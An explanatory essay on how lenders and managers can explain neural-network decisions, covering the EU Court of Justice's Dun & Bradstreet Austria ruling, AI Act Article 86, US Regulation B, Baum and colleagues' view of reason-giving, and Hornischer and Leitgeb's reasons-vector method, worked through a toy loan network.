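The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which assesses people's credit, had rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, even though she had been refused.

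Dun & Bradstreet had not made the final decision. But the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release about the judgment, she must be able to understand which of her data the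 company used and how.

The loan network shows why "equal weight" may be a bad explanation. The phrase is true for the refused applicant, because £1 less debt raises the score by the same amount as £1 more income. But for the applicant with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £30,000, the penalty for high debt also applies, so £1 less debt raises the score one and a half times as much as £1 more income. That applicant could have got the loan with £5,000 more income or about £3,300 less debt. These counterfactuals are easy to understand and true of the network.

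The judgment therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible. The company doesn't have to justify the refusal, although the explanation is meant to help the customer contest it. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a year of scores calculated in the same way, so that the customer could check the explanation. The Court did not adopt this list. If a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

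Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a lender, this mainly means giving an understandable account of how it decided. The lender does not have to describe the network's full computation or justify the decision.

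Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lender can't assume that the postponement covers it.

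In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or tell them they can request those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if an applicant can't see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. This duty puts faithfulness before intelligibility and doesn't require a justification, though other rules forbid lenders to discriminate.

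A lender may still have little reason to explain itself well, as the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg said in a talk that Jessica Hullman summarised on a statistics blog. Luxburg argued that different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, so a company can choose one that is faithful by some definition but hides something important.

Suppose a lender's network also subtracts 1 from the score of anyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant there with an income of £35,000 and a debt of £15,000 scores 1, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender could truthfully say either "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income" or "You would have got the loan in another postcode." Neither the GDPR, as the Court interprets it, nor the US rule would allow the lender to hide its use of postcodes. But an applicant who hears only about income has no reason to suspect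 that the postcode mattered.

Luxburg also doubted that well-meaning companies can always explain large networks. Many methods divide a score among the inputs, but to reproduce the network exactly, they may need a separate term for every group of inputs that the network combines, and 20 inputs can form more than a million groups. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to summarise the whole network. It is less serious for an applicant who wants to know how two applications compare, because the lender can run the network on both and compare the scores however many groups there are.

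### Why a person in charge needs reasons

The person who acts on a network's advice needs an explanation too. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can be morally responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. They imagine Herbert, a manager who uses an AI system to help him decide whom to hire. The system advises against hiring April, a black woman, because of her race and gender, and Herbert follows its advice. He knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. If he had good grounds to trust the system, he isn't to blame for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is.

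Now suppose Herbert had ranked April among the best three candidates and the system had not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation adds little when it matches the manager's judgment, and undermines the manager's responsibility when it doesn't. They concede that a good record of past recommendations can sometimes settle the disagreement, but for tasks like hiring it is often hard to establish which judgment was right.

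Baum and colleagues recommend explanations that state the system's reasons. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, even if these are false or irrelevant. Baum and colleagues want to know a system's motivating reasons, because these reveal its mistakes. They use the term loosely, for any information that plays the right part in producing the output, and don't claim that the system is aware of that information.

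A counterfactual may not be enough for this purpose. In another version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert can't tell from this whether the system counts the bribe as evidence against April's character or only ignores her degree because of it. He might accept one reason and reject the other.

Baum and colleagues admit that a network may have no reasoning process, or may have one that people can't understand. They suggest approximating it with a simpler system whose reasons people can state. Rudin's objection to simplified models applies here too. If the simpler system is wrong about April, Herbert may discriminate with more confidence than before. To be responsible, a manager therefore needs an explanation that both gives reasons and is faithful to the network.

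### Calculating what a unit is a reason for

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to find reasons inside the network itself. They run the network on a sample of cases and list a unit's activation in each. This list is the unit's reasons vector. To find out how strongly the unit speaks for a statement A, they weight every case by e raised to the power of the unit's activation and see how the odds of A change:

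strength = ½ · log(odds of A after weighting / odds of A before)

Four invented past borrowers show how this works in the loan network.

| Income | Debt | h1 | h2 | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £10,000 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| £30,000 | £10,000 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| £50,000 | £30,000 | 1 | 1 | no |
| £20,000 | £10,000 | 0 | 0 | no |

Before weighting, the odds that a borrower repaid are 2 to 2, or 1. Weighting by h1 changes them to (e² + e)/(e + 1) = e, or about 2.72, so h1 is evidence for "this borrower repaid", with a strength of ½ · log(e) = 0.5. Weighting by h2 gives odds of 2/(e + 1), or about 0.54, so h2 is evidence against repayment, with a strength of about −0.31.

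"Reason" here means roughly what it means when someone calls dark clouds a reason to expect rain. The formula measures how well a unit's activation indicates that a statement is true in the chosen sample. Like a probe, it doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. A hidden unit that always equalled h1 but had no connection to the output would also have a strength of 0.5. The strength also depends on scale, so doubling h1 and halving its weight on the output would raise it from 0.5 to 1 without changing any score.

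Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore also test their results by intervention. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and calculated each unit's reasons from 1,024 images. For a given digit, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction from their current values. This changed the network's answer every time for nine of the ten digits. Making the network name a particular wrong digit was harder, working about 60% of the time for seven digits.

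Hornischer and Leitgeb also tested a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the few units that counted most strongly for and against the model's answer reversed it in about 98% of the cases the model had got right. These results show that the selected units can affect the output. But the interventions may set activations to values that no real image or review produces, so they are weaker evidence of how the network normally decides. Hornischer and Leitgeb want tests on larger models and harder tasks.

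The method can also change what a network learns. A digit network trained to have stronger reasons for correct answers stayed above 99% accuracy and resisted adversarial examples better. At one level of added noise, it classified 78.6% of images correctly, compared with 69.9% for a network with ordinary training. In another experiment, a network used US census data to predict whether people's incomes exceeded a threshold. Training the network to have equally strong reasons for men and women improved one measure of fairness at each of two thresholds without reducing accuracy.

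None of this makes a unit's reason a good reason to refuse a loan. In the lender's records, the activity of a unit that responds to postcodes might be strong evidence against repayment, and interventions might show that the network uses it. Herbert's counterpart at the bank would then know one of the network's motivating reasons, in Baum and colleagues' sense, but would still have to decide whether a postcode should count.

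### What the network can supply and what the lender must add

A statistical fit can meet more of these expectations than its critics suggest. Rerunning the network on altered applications provides the comparisons people ask for, helps a US lender state its reasons, and may satisfy the Court of Justice. It doesn't require hidden units that match familiar concepts or a causal model of borrowers.

Someone at the lender still has to find out which comparison the applicant has in mind, leave out what she already knows and answer her next question. A language model could do some of this, but the lender would have to check its answers against the network that made the decision. If the applicant wants to know why people with small margins miss payments, someone has to study borrowers to find out.

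Only people can justify the decision, since the network didn't choose to lend on the basis of income and debt or set the score needed for approval. If the applicant says that her debt is £10,000, not £15,000, the lender can correct the entry and run the network again. But if she says that a margin of £15,000 should be enough, she needs an answer from someone with the authority to change the rule, who will have to apply the same reason to the next applicant.
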